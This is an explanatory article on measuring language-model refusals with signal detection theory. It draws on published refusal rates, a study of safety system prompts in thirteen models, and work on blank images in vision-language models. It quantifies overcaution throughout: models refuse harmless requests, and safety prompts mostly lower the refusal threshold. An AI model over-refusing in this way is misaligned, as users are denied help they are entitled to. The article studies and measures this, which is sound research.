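# Separating discrimination ability from refusal threshold in language model safety behaviour

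## Two kinds of refusal error and how signal detection theory separates their causes

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer most requests and refuse the rest. Developers train them to refuse, mostly to keep them from helping with violence, fraud, harassment or self-harm. This training can go wrong in two ways. A model may answer a request it should refuse (under-refusal) or refuse one it should answer (over-refusal). In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give an example of over-refusal in which Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, refused to say where to buy a can of coke because it mistook the drink for the drug.

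A model may under-refuse because it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it tells them apart well enough but refuses only when a request seems very harmful. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics developed by engineers and psychologists in the mid-twentieth century, provides a separate measure for each cause. Discrimination measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the refusal threshold measures how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses. To calculate either measure, a tester needs data on refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

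### Four outcomes and two rates

Here, a request is harmful if a test's designers think a model should refuse it, and harmless if they think the model should answer it. People will disagree with some of these judgements. The model either refuses or answers each request, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss (under-refusal) |
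| Harmless request | False refusal (over-refusal) | Correct answer |

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-refusal rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Psychologists call F the false-alarm rate. The right-hand column adds no information, because the two shares in each row add up to 100%.

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests in English. The model refuses 900 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, so H is 90% and F is 10%. The developer then translates all 2,000 requests into two other languages, B and C. The model refuses only 720 of the harmful requests in each language, so H drops to 72% in both. Anyone who tested only the harmful requests would see the same failure in both languages and would probably recommend the same fix.

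The model refuses 24 of the harmless requests in B, far fewer than in English, and 280 in C, far more. So in B it has become less likely to refuse requests of either kind, while in C it confuses harmful requests with harmless ones.

Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. The perfect score is worthless as evidence about memory, because a person with total amnesia who says yes to everything would score the same. The test must also include new faces to distinguish a good memory from a habit of saying yes. Wixted says that leaving out new items is surprisingly common in the research literature. An AI safety test made up entirely of harmful requests has the same flaw, because a model that refuses every message scores 100%.

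### Apparent harm and the threshold

Signal detection theory models yes-or-no decisions. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of deciding whether someone is walking towards you on a foggy street at night, based on the sound of footsteps, a faint smell of perfume and a vague outline. The theory assumes that your brain combines all this into a single number for the strength of the evidence, and that you conclude "yes" when the number is high enough. The number tends to be larger when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street will sometimes yield a larger number than an occupied one.

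For refusals, the single number is apparent harm. A request to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) contains a violent verb, so it has more apparent harm than a question about the weather, although both are harmless. A harmful request in bland words may have little apparent harm. If we could measure the apparent harm of every request in a test and plot the values, the harmful and harmless requests would form two overlapping humps, with the harmless one further to the left. The model refuses every request above its threshold. H and F are the fractions of the harmful and harmless humps, respectively, that lie above that threshold.

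Moving the threshold left raises both H and F, because the model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Moving it right lowers both. No movement of the threshold can raise H while lowering F. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this requires less overlap between the two distributions.

In people, much of the variation comes from noise in the nervous system, so the same faint tone sounds louder on one trial than on the next. Language models also have a source of randomness, a setting called temperature that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, but it seems to matter little for refusals. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for two models on a set of difficult harmless requests. The refusal rate of Claude 3 Haiku fell from 96.2% to 95.5%, and that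 of Llama 2 7B from 87.4% to 85.5%. The spread of each hump must therefore come mostly from differences in the requests' wording and subject. So a discrimination score describes a model's performance on a particular set of requests, and using harmless requests that look more like harmful ones will lower the score even if the model has not changed.

### From two rates to d' and c

The calculation also assumes that apparent harm is normally distributed for both harmful and harmless requests, with the same standard deviation. This is called the equal-variance model. Apparent harm has no natural unit, so we can measure it in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means.

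Discrimination, d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the two means. The harmful mean is then at d'/2 and the harmless mean at −d'/2. The refusal threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off on the same scale. Psychologists call it the criterion, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term *refusal threshold*. When c is 0, the cut-off is midway between the means. The model leans towards refusing when c is negative and towards answering when c is positive.

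One more tool is necessary, the function z, which turns a share into a distance. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so z(50%) = 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so z(90%) = 1.28, and by symmetry z(10%) = −1.28. (In a spreadsheet the function is NORM.S.INV.) The share of the harmful hump above the threshold depends only on how far its mean lies above c, and the same goes for the harmless hump. Hence

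z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives discrimination, and adding them gives the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

In English the model has z(H) = 1.28 and z(F) = −1.28, so d' = 2.56 and c = 0. For language B, z(72%) = 0.58 and z(2.4%) = −1.98, which gives the same d' of 2.56 and a threshold of 0.7. For language C, z(72%) = 0.58 again but z(28%) = −0.58, so c stays at 0 and d' falls to 1.17. (These values of d' and c come from unrounded rates.)

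| | H | F | d' | c | Average share correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Language B | 72% | 2.4% | 2.56 | 0.7 | 85% | 0.97 |
| Language C | 72% | 28% | 1.17 | 0 | 72% | 0.80 |

The fifth column shows why researchers use z instead of a simpler summary, such as the average of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Under the equal-variance model, the language model discriminates equally well in English and B but has a higher threshold in B. Its average is nonetheless lower in B, which would lead a reader to conclude that it understands requests less well there. Wixted gives a similar example from face recognition. One participant recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of new ones, while another has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of 2.0, but their average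 scores are 84% and 74%. Stanislaw and Todorov list other measures with the same defect, including the difference H − F, which is 80 points in English and 70 in B.

The definition of c varies between textbooks. Landy measures it from the mean of the noise distribution (here, the harmless one) rather than from the midpoint, and on that scale the English threshold is 1.28.

### The ROC curve

A pair of H and F values measured under one condition is an operating point. As the threshold moves from far right to far left with d' fixed, the operating point moves from 0% on both rates to 100% on both, tracing the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for a given d' is H = Φ(z(F) + d'), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a share. English and language B lie on the same curve, while language C lies on a lower one.

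The curves show how much the false-refusal rate would rise if the developer fixed each language by changing only the threshold. Suppose the developer wants the model to refuse 90% of harmful requests in every language. Both B and C would need a threshold about 0.7 lower. The false-refusal rate would rise from 2.4% to 10% in B, matching English, and from 28% to 55% in C. Which point on a curve is best is a separate question that depends on how bad each kind of error is.

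The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, sums up a whole curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request has more apparent harm than a randomly chosen harmless one: 0.5 if the model cannot tell them apart, 1 if it never confuses them. Under the equal-variance model the formula is short. The difference between the two values has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two add, so

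AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

That comes to 0.97 for English and B and 0.80 for C, so in C about one harmless request in five would look more harmful than the harmful request it was paired with.

An AUC or ROC curve derived from one operating point is an extrapolation. If apparent harm varied more among harmful requests than among harmless ones, the calculated d' would change with the threshold, and a single pair of rates could not show this.

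### Rates of 0 and 100%

A good model may refuse every harmful request in a test, and these formulas then give no finite d'. A normal distribution has no end, so z(100%) is infinite and z(0%) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests in each set before computing the rates. Stanislaw and Todorov report that its advocates apply it whether or not a rate is extreme. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) adopts it for refusals.

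The correction has little effect at ordinary rates. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, d' falls from 2.56 to 2.52. The effect is larger at extreme rates, because the corrected value then depends on the size of the test. A model that refuses 20 out of 20 harmful requests gets H = 20.5/21 and z(H) = 1.98, while one that refuses 200 out of 200 gets H = 200.5/201 and z(H) = 2.81. The second model's d' is 0.83 higher only because its test was longer.

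Wixted prefers a better experiment to a correction when many participants score 0% or 100%, because such scores mean the task was too easy. Some refusal tests now have the same problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it covers refuse between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' test suite. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so these rates correspond to between one and seven refusals. That difference of six refusals changes d' by 0.74, more than half the difference in d' between language C and English.

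### Where the method and the harmless requests came from

*Theory of Signal Detectability* traces signal detection theory to communication engineers of the early 1940s, who used statistical decision theory to analyse noisy channels. The standard example, also used in *Chapter 8 Signal Detection Theory*, is a radar operator who has to tell the lights that mean aircraft from the lights that mean rain. Wixted traces the psychological side further back, to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that sensations vary from moment to moment as physical measurements do. The engineering and psychological work came together in the early 1950s, and in 1966 David Green and John Swets published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, the book that most later work cites.

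Psychologists soon took the method outside the laboratory. Stanislaw and Todorov mention jurors, whose willingness to convict changes with the judge's definition of reasonable doubt, while their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants stays the same. They also mention factory inspectors, who catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors could no longer see the faults.

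To apply this to language models, researchers needed harmless requests that a model might refuse. Hardly any model refuses ordinary requests, such as explaining photosynthesis, so F would stay near zero if they were used. Röttger and colleagues wrote more suitable requests by hand for XSTest, which has ten types of harmless request with 25 examples each. Every example shares vocabulary with something dangerous. The types include homonyms (the can of coke), figures of speech such as killing time, violence in video games, definitions, historical events, and questions about the private data of fictional characters. XSTest also has 200 harmful requests, most of them minimal edits of the harmless ones, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. Röttger and colleagues added these to catch models that answer everything, which would score perfectly on the harmless requests alone.

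OR-Bench is larger and almost entirely machine-generated. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and then rewrite each one into five requests that sound harmful but are not. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless, and about 80,000 passed. One of these asks for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered", which a model might understandably refuse. The benchmark also has about 600 harmful requests and a hard set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, of roughly 1,000 harmless requests selected because at least three of the largest or newest models had refused them.

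That selection raises F for the models used in it. Claude 2.1 refuses 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard set. Values of d' from the hard set are therefore low by design and can be unfair to particular models.

### Threshold and discrimination in published rates

Cui and colleagues published both refusal rates for 32 models. They did not compute d' or c, but both can be calculated from those rates. The models below date from 2023 and 2024. H is the refusal rate on the harmful set, and F is the rate on the hard harmless set.

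| Model | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43 | −0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.71 | −0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 78.7% | 9.7% | 2.10 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.7% | 37.7% | 1.11 | −0.24 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is a clear case of a moved threshold. Between the first and last release, over-refusal (column F) fell by more than three quarters, but Cui and colleagues noticed that the later model also answered many more harmful requests. In signal detection terms, d' ended where it began, and the whole change is a rise of 1.3 in the threshold. The June release fits this pattern slightly less well because its d' is nearly 0.3 higher. OpenAI may have improved discrimination and then lost the gain, though with some 600 harmful requests, a difference of that size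 could partly be chance.

Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B are real examples of the contrast between languages B and C, with identical hit rates and very different false-refusal rates. A leaderboard that tested only harmful requests would rank them equal. On these figures, Gemini separates harmful from harmless requests much better, and it also has the higher threshold. Some of the gap in d' may come from how Cui and colleagues built the hard set, since models' refusals determined its contents. Llama 3 70B, then the largest model in its family, was probably one of those models, and the older Gemini model probably was not. We can't tell from the two rates how much of the gap this explains.

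Across all 32 models, the two refusal rates rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a sign that most models achieve safety by over-refusing. Models with equal discrimination and different thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would models whose discrimination differs moderately and whose thresholds differ a lot. A correlation cannot distinguish these two cases.

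### What counts as a refusal

H and F depend on which answers are counted as refusals, and many answers are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. Röttger and colleagues, who labelled answers by hand, found that Llama 2 sometimes said it could not condone killing time at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. They called this a partial refusal. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 97.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest and 14% of the harmless ones. Including partial refusals raises these figures to 100% and 29.6%. After the log-linear correction, including them lowers c from −0.42 to −1.14 but raises d' only from 3.0 to 3.3. Two teams that define refusal differently could therefore report very different thresholds for the same model.

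Automatic labels also contain errors. The simplest method searches for stock phrases, and it counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Phrase matching also mislabels newer models' answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that it gives GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when a judge reads the answers, and Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5%. Most recent studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that reads and labels each answer.

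### Refusal behaviour and recognition of harm

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, d' measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. They warn that it does not directly measure the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

An exercise in *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, shows how a person's answers can misrepresent what he perceives. A construction worker sues his employer, claiming that noise on the site has left him totally deaf. In a hearing test, he reports a tone on 50% of the silent trials but only 10% of the trials with a tone. A deaf man would have equal rates and a d' near zero. The worker's d' is −1.28, so he must be able to distinguish tones from silence quite well and is denying the tones he hears. A language model's answers can also fail to reflect its internal processing, even if it isn't lying. Gupta and Tanwisuth count an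 answer as a non-refusal if it declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a safe alternative. A model that answers more harmful requests this way will have a lower H and, other things equal, a lower d', even though it has detected the harm.

Interpreting the threshold requires the same care. Landy points out that the rates stay the same if both distributions and the threshold shift along the scale by the same amount, so behaviour determines only their relative positions. In language B, the model may have raised its threshold, or the threshold may be where it was in English and translation may have lowered the apparent harm of every request, harmful and harmless, by the same amount. Both explanations give d' = 2.56 and c = 0.7, and only examining the model's internals could distinguish them.

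A refusal from a commercial system may not come from the model, because some providers run a separate classifier that stops a request before or while the model answers. On the hard OR-Bench requests, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that such a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and that the model itself wrote a refusal on another 6.2%. The classifier therefore produced nearly three quarters of what a benchmark would report as the model's over-refusal, and a d' or c computed from the total describes the classifier and the model together.

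## System prompts in thirteen models

A developer whose model answers too many harmful requests can retrain it or add a few sentences to its system prompt. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious option to try first. The added sentences might raise d', or they might only lower c and increase over-refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested which of these happens.

### The prompts and the requests

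They wrote system prompts in eight families, each built around one priority.

| Family | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Answer | Help directly whenever possible |
| Refuse | Put preventing harm ahead of finishing the task |
| Clarify | Ask when the user's intent is unclear |
| Evidence | Don't guess when information is missing |
| Safe Help | Give whatever part of the help is safe |
| Hierarchy | Put system instructions above the user's |
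| Source Isolation | Don't obey commands inside documents or web pages |
| Transform | Treat supplied text as material to summarise or classify |

Each family has three levels of clarity. In the Refuse family, a vague prompt gives little more than a general instruction to put safety first. An explicit prompt specifies what to refuse, such as requests for dangerous instructions. An explicit prompt with fallback adds a rule for doubtful cases, such as asking one clarifying question. Each level in each family has three wordings, which makes 72 prompts in total. Each model received the same requests under every prompt, so differences in its refusals can be attributed to the prompt.

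The requests used to calculate d' and c were the 450 in XSTest and 400 harmful ones from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. In total, 600 were harmful and 250 were harmless. Ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered all 850. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest, because running them is expensive. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which labelled each answer without access to the request or the system prompt.

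### The threshold moved more than discrimination

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d' and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity, pooling the three wordings. They measured each factor's influence by partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors' effects are removed. For model identity, this was .914 on d' and .942 on c, so models differ greatly on both. For prompt family, it was .080 on d' and .286 on c, and for clarity, it was .014 on d' and .188 on c.

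The mean threshold was .553 under Answer prompts and .302 under Refuse prompts, and all 13 models had a lower threshold under Refuse. Mean d' was higher under Answer prompts (2.46) than under Evidence (2.25) or Clarify prompts (2.28), but most other pairs of prompt families did not differ significantly, and the direction of the differences varied from model to model.

The gap of 0.21 in d' between Answer and Evidence affects refusals much less than the gap of 0.25 in c between Answer and Refuse, although the two gaps are almost the same size. Moving the threshold c by 0.25 changes both z(H) and z(F) by 0.25, whereas raising d' by 0.21 at a fixed threshold changes each by only about 0.1.

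Clearer prompts also lowered the threshold. Mean c fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for those with a fallback, while d' barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). I am cautious about attributing the drop to clarity itself, though.

The vague Answer, Clarify, Evidence and Safe Help prompts never mention refusing, while most of their fallback versions instruct models to refuse harmful requests. Models may refuse more often with the longer fallback versions simply because most of them mention refusal.

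### What the shift costs

The formulas for d' and c can also be used in reverse to calculate refusal rates from a threshold. The figures below assume that both families have a d' of 2.37, roughly the average in the experiment.

| Prompt family | c | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | .553 | 74% | 4% |
| Refuse | .302 | 81% | 7% |

Switching from an Answer prompt to a Refuse prompt would make this average model refuse about 75 more of every 1,000 harmful requests and about 27 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. If a service receives more than about three borderline harmless requests for each harmful one, the switch adds more errors than it removes. The switch may still be worthwhile because answering a harmful request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. To gain the same 75 refusals without refusing more harmless requests, a prompt would have to raise d' by 0.25, which is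 more than the difference in d' between Answer and Evidence prompts.

The change from vague prompts to prompts with a fallback is smaller. H rises from 75% to 80% and F from 4.6% to 5.8%.

### Eight harmful requests

The weakest data in the experiment come from the commercial models. All 13 models were tested on the same 28 requests, 20 harmless and 8 harmful, which make up nearly the whole test for the commercial models. Each condition uses three wordings, giving 60 harmless and 24 harmful trials. With the log-linear correction, a model that makes no mistakes has H = 24.5/25 and F = 0.5/61, so its d' is 2.05 + 2.40 = 4.45, the maximum possible in any one condition. On the full set of 850 requests, the maximum is about 6.7.

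Small samples also make the estimates unstable. If a flawless model answers one of the 24 harmful trials, its d' drops from 4.45 to 3.95 and its c rises by 0.25, as much as the average difference between Refuse and Answer prompts. The 24 trials are also not independent, because a model that answers a harmful request under one wording will often answer it under the other two. If a flawless model answers one of the eight requests under all three wordings, its d' drops by almost 1.

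Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the average error that small samples cause, using a slightly different correction. When the true d' is 4, the average estimate is too low with eight trials of each kind (2.93) or 32 (3.88), and too high with 128 (4.12). Miller concluded that 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough for a d' below 3, but that a d' near 5 requires up to 1,000. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated the log-linear correction and found that the average estimate was always too low.

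This makes the ranking of models unreliable near the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with a d' of 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 3.14, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B with 3.02 and, two places lower, Claude Opus 5.5 with 2.88. (These averages also pool the clarity levels, which raises the maximum d' for each prompt family to 5.24.) Gemma's score comes from 850 requests, including all of HarmBench, while the commercial models' scores come from about 30 requests from XSTest alone. The order could easily change if all the models were tested on the same full set of requests.

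The finding about prompts is more robust. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the 28 shared requests and, separately, on the ten open-weight models alone. The table gives partial eta squared for each version.

| Data | Family, on d' | Family, on c | Clarity, on d' | Clarity, on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, all available requests | .080 | .286 | .014 | .188 |
| 13 models, 28 shared requests | .060 | .215 | .013 | .098 |
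| 10 open-weight models, 850 requests | .063 | .360 | .002 | .260 |

The 28-request version makes the models comparable by giving them all the same test, but that test is small and has a low ceiling. The ten-model version is the better reply to the objection because it has plenty of requests, and it shows a sharper contrast between c and d' than the main analysis. It is still uncertain whether the commercial models behave the same way, because the evidence on them comes from so few harmful requests.

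### Six kinds of answer

To calculate d' and c, Gupta and Tanwisuth had to sort answers into refusals and everything else, but the judge's labels distinguished six types of answer. The table shows how often each type occurred under the prompt family meant to encourage it and under the other families.

| Type of answer | What the model does | Other families | Matching family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Answers the request | 43.0% | 49.0% |
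| Refusal | Declines and offers no concrete alternative | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Clarification | Asks for information before acting | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe help | Withholds the unsafe part and offers a safe alternative | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Hierarchy preservation | Cites a higher-priority instruction and follows it | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Source isolation | Treats quoted text as material, not as commands | 0.2% | 1.0% |

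Every family made its own type of answer more common, though none came close to guaranteeing it. These shares also cover 2,520 requests from IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. Those requests make up three quarters of the full set, so the share of clarifying questions among the harmful and harmless requests alone could be quite different from a third.

Sorting responses only into refusals and answers hides much of the change between system prompts. Compliance fell from 46.0% with vague prompts to 41.0% with prompts that included a fallback, but refusal rose by only 2.9 points. The rest were other types of response, mainly clarifying questions and safe help, or the two types that deal with conflicting instructions.

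The split can also distort d'. When a model responds to a harmful request with a question, the calculation counts a miss, just as it would if the model had given full instructions. Suppose a model refuses 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, and a Clarify prompt then turns a tenth of the refusals in each group into questions. H falls to 72.9% and F to 6.3%, which lowers d' from 2.35 to 2.14, even though the model is no worse at spotting harm. This drop is slightly larger than the measured gap between Answer and Clarify prompts, so that gap may come from the scoring.

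Responses that decline a request but offer safe help raise the same problem, and studies count them differently. If a model declines to explain how to smash a piñata and suggests decorating it instead, Röttger and colleagues count this as a full refusal, while Gupta and Tanwisuth count it as a non-refusal.

The choice matters more for newer models, because some developers now train them to give this kind of answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. During training, the reward for an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, and a helpful alternative can earn a high reward even when the model withholds what the user asked for. One of the paper's examples is a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a neutrally worded version in full but refused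 outright when a more suspicious-sounding version asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures from its answer to the neutral version and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. If that question were in a set of harmful requests, Gupta and Tanwisuth's method would score both o3's full answer and GPT-5's cautious one as misses.

### How far to trust the labels

One person labelled 105 answers from the commercial models, and the labels matched the judge's on 72 of them (68.6%). However, d' and c depend only on whether an answer counts as a refusal, and the published breakdown implies that the person and the judge differed on that for only 10 to 14 of the 105 answers.

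Most of the other disagreements involved safe help. The person gave that label to 27 answers. The judge gave it to only five of those, and labelled 15 of the others compliance and six refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth later reviewed the six and found that all of them offered specific alternatives or support, which is safe help by their own definitions. The low shares of safe help in the table above are therefore probably its least reliable figures.

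Comparisons between prompts will mostly hold if the judge makes the same mistakes under every prompt, but a prompt could change the style of a model's refusals and, with it, the judge's error rate. The same judge model labelled each answer three times, so the three labels can share a mistake. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, by contrast, used a second model to check its labels. The human check also does not cover the ten open-weight models, which supplied most of the data.

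### Larger shifts and models without a system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth extrapolated an ROC curve for each model from its average d' instead of moving the threshold step by step, so the curves and their AUCs contain no evidence beyond d'.

The equal-variance assumption probably causes little error for shifts as small as those between prompt families. If the standard deviation of apparent harm were 25% larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, lowering the threshold by 0.25 would raise z(F) by 0.25 and z(H) by 0.20, so the calculated d' would fall by only 0.05.

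Adding a safety prompt where there was none can cause a much larger shift, but the main analysis excludes that comparison. Röttger and colleagues' hand-labelled XSTest results allow the comparison for two models from 2023. The table counts only full refusals and applies the log-linear correction to d' and c.

| Model | System prompt | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 97.5% | 14% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
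| Llama 2 70B | Meta's original | 99.5% | 38% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Llama 2 fits the pattern of a moved threshold, with a slight loss of discrimination. Mistral fits less well because its d' rose by 0.8 while its threshold fell by 1.4, so the prompt seems to have made its refusals better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral's developers had deliberately released the model without moderation, so it may have been able to recognise harmful requests all along and needed an instruction to act on that. Unequal variance could also explain the rise, since it could change d' considerably over such a large shift in threshold.

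Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, studied how safety prompts affect the internal activations of eight small open models. They wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless "how to" questions that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recycling, and recorded each model's activations just before it answered. The activations for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably increase the separation, but it moved both sets in similar directions, towards the region where the model tends to refuse. This supports the idea that a prompt can improve refusals without improving recognition of harmful questions.

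Their refusal rates are less conclusive. For Vicuna, a safety prompt raised H from 79% to 95% and F from 1% to 8%, which leaves d' at about 3.0 and lowers c from 0.7 to −0.1. But five of the eight models refused none of the harmless questions without a prompt, so their starting d' depends heavily on the correction, and the questions were too easy to show whether discrimination improved.

A small class experiment at Harvard, *Can we prompt our way to safety*, found that safety prompts raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had only three runs per condition and no significance tests.

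Giving each model a single threshold is also a simplification, because a prompt can affect some subjects more than others. With its safety prompt, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but complied with nearly identical requests about disabled and trans people.

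## A blank image added to the request

In vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, adding even a plain white image to a request can change whether the model refuses it. Nobody wants an irrelevant image to have this effect, whereas a threshold shift from a system prompt is partly intended, because developers write system prompts to change a model's behaviour.

Early evidence pointed in opposite directions. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave 1,110 harmful requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them as text alone and to 56.9% with a blank image. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, however, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B, after extra safety training, refused 17.6% of harmless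 instructions as text and 42.2% with a white image. Each comparison used only one kind of request, harmful or harmless, so neither can separate a change in refusal threshold from a change in discrimination ability.

### Twenty-two settings

For *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Haoyu Zhang and colleagues sent 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard set and 655 harmful ones from the same benchmark. They sent each request with and without a blank white image. None of the requests mentions an image. They tested the five models that have an optional reasoning mode with it on and off, which gave 22 settings in total.

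The hard set is useful here because false-refusal rates on it vary widely across models. With text alone, they ranged from 3.5% to 87.4%, so in most settings the rate had room to rise or fall.

The blank image moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, counting only changes whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Models became stricter in ten of these settings and looser in seven. Changes are given here in c, so negative numbers mean stricter, whereas Zhang and colleagues report stricter shifts as positive. The changes ran from −0.76 in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking to +0.95 in MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning on, and their average size was 0.42. The gap between Answer and Refuse system prompts was 0.25, though on different models and requests.

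One of the 22 comparisons would be expected to look clear by chance. When the intervals were widened to allow for this, 16 of the 17 shifts remained clear. The labels also seem reliable. Those from the main judge, Gemma 4 31B, matched those from a second judge, Llama 3 70B, on 95.3% of about 86,000 answers. The second judge's labels gave a clear shift in 18 settings. Sixteen shifts were clear under both judges, and each had the same direction under both.

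### A check without the normal distributions

Both d' and c assume the equal-variance model, so Zhang and colleagues added a check that makes no assumption about how apparent harm is distributed. Within each set of requests, they counted those that a model refused only with the image (a) and those that it refused only without it (b). The logarithm of a/b, with 0.5 added to each count, is positive if the image creates more refusals than it removes and negative if it removes more than it creates.

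For Qwen3-VL-2B, this figure is 2.47 on the harmless requests, so the model newly refused about twelve for each one it newly answered. On the harmful requests, the figure is 1.65, or about five to one.

The change was clear for both sets in 14 settings, and in each of these the two sets moved in the same direction. A shift in the refusal threshold should produce this pattern, though the check can't rule out that discrimination changed as well.

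### Three settings worked through

The refusal threshold accounts for most of the change in two of the table's three settings, but not in the third. LLaVA-1.5 Clean is a retrained version of the LLaVA model that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Setting | Input | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | Blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
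| Qwen3-VL-2B | Text only | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.53 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Blank image | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.19 | −1.25 |
| Pixtral-12B | Text only | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Pixtral-12B | Blank image | 23.8% | 4.2% | 1.01 | 1.21 |

For LLaVA-1.5 Clean, the blank image changed almost only the refusal threshold. The hit rate fell by more than half, but d' barely changed, and lowering the threshold by 0.85 would restore the original hit and false-alarm rates.

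The blank image mainly shifts Qwen3-VL-2B's threshold in the other direction, toward refusal, with some loss of discrimination. If d' had stayed at 1.53 while c fell by 0.73, the model would have refused about 68% of the harmless requests. It refused 74.1%, a rise of 34 points, and the threshold shift accounts for about 28 of them.

Pixtral-12B counts as one of the seven looser settings because its c clearly rose, by 0.29. The blank image halved its refusals of harmful requests but barely changed its refusals of harmless ones: z(H) fell by 0.67 and z(F) rose by 0.07. Because c is minus the average of the two, the fall in z(H) was enough to raise it. When only one rate changes, d' changes by twice as much as c.

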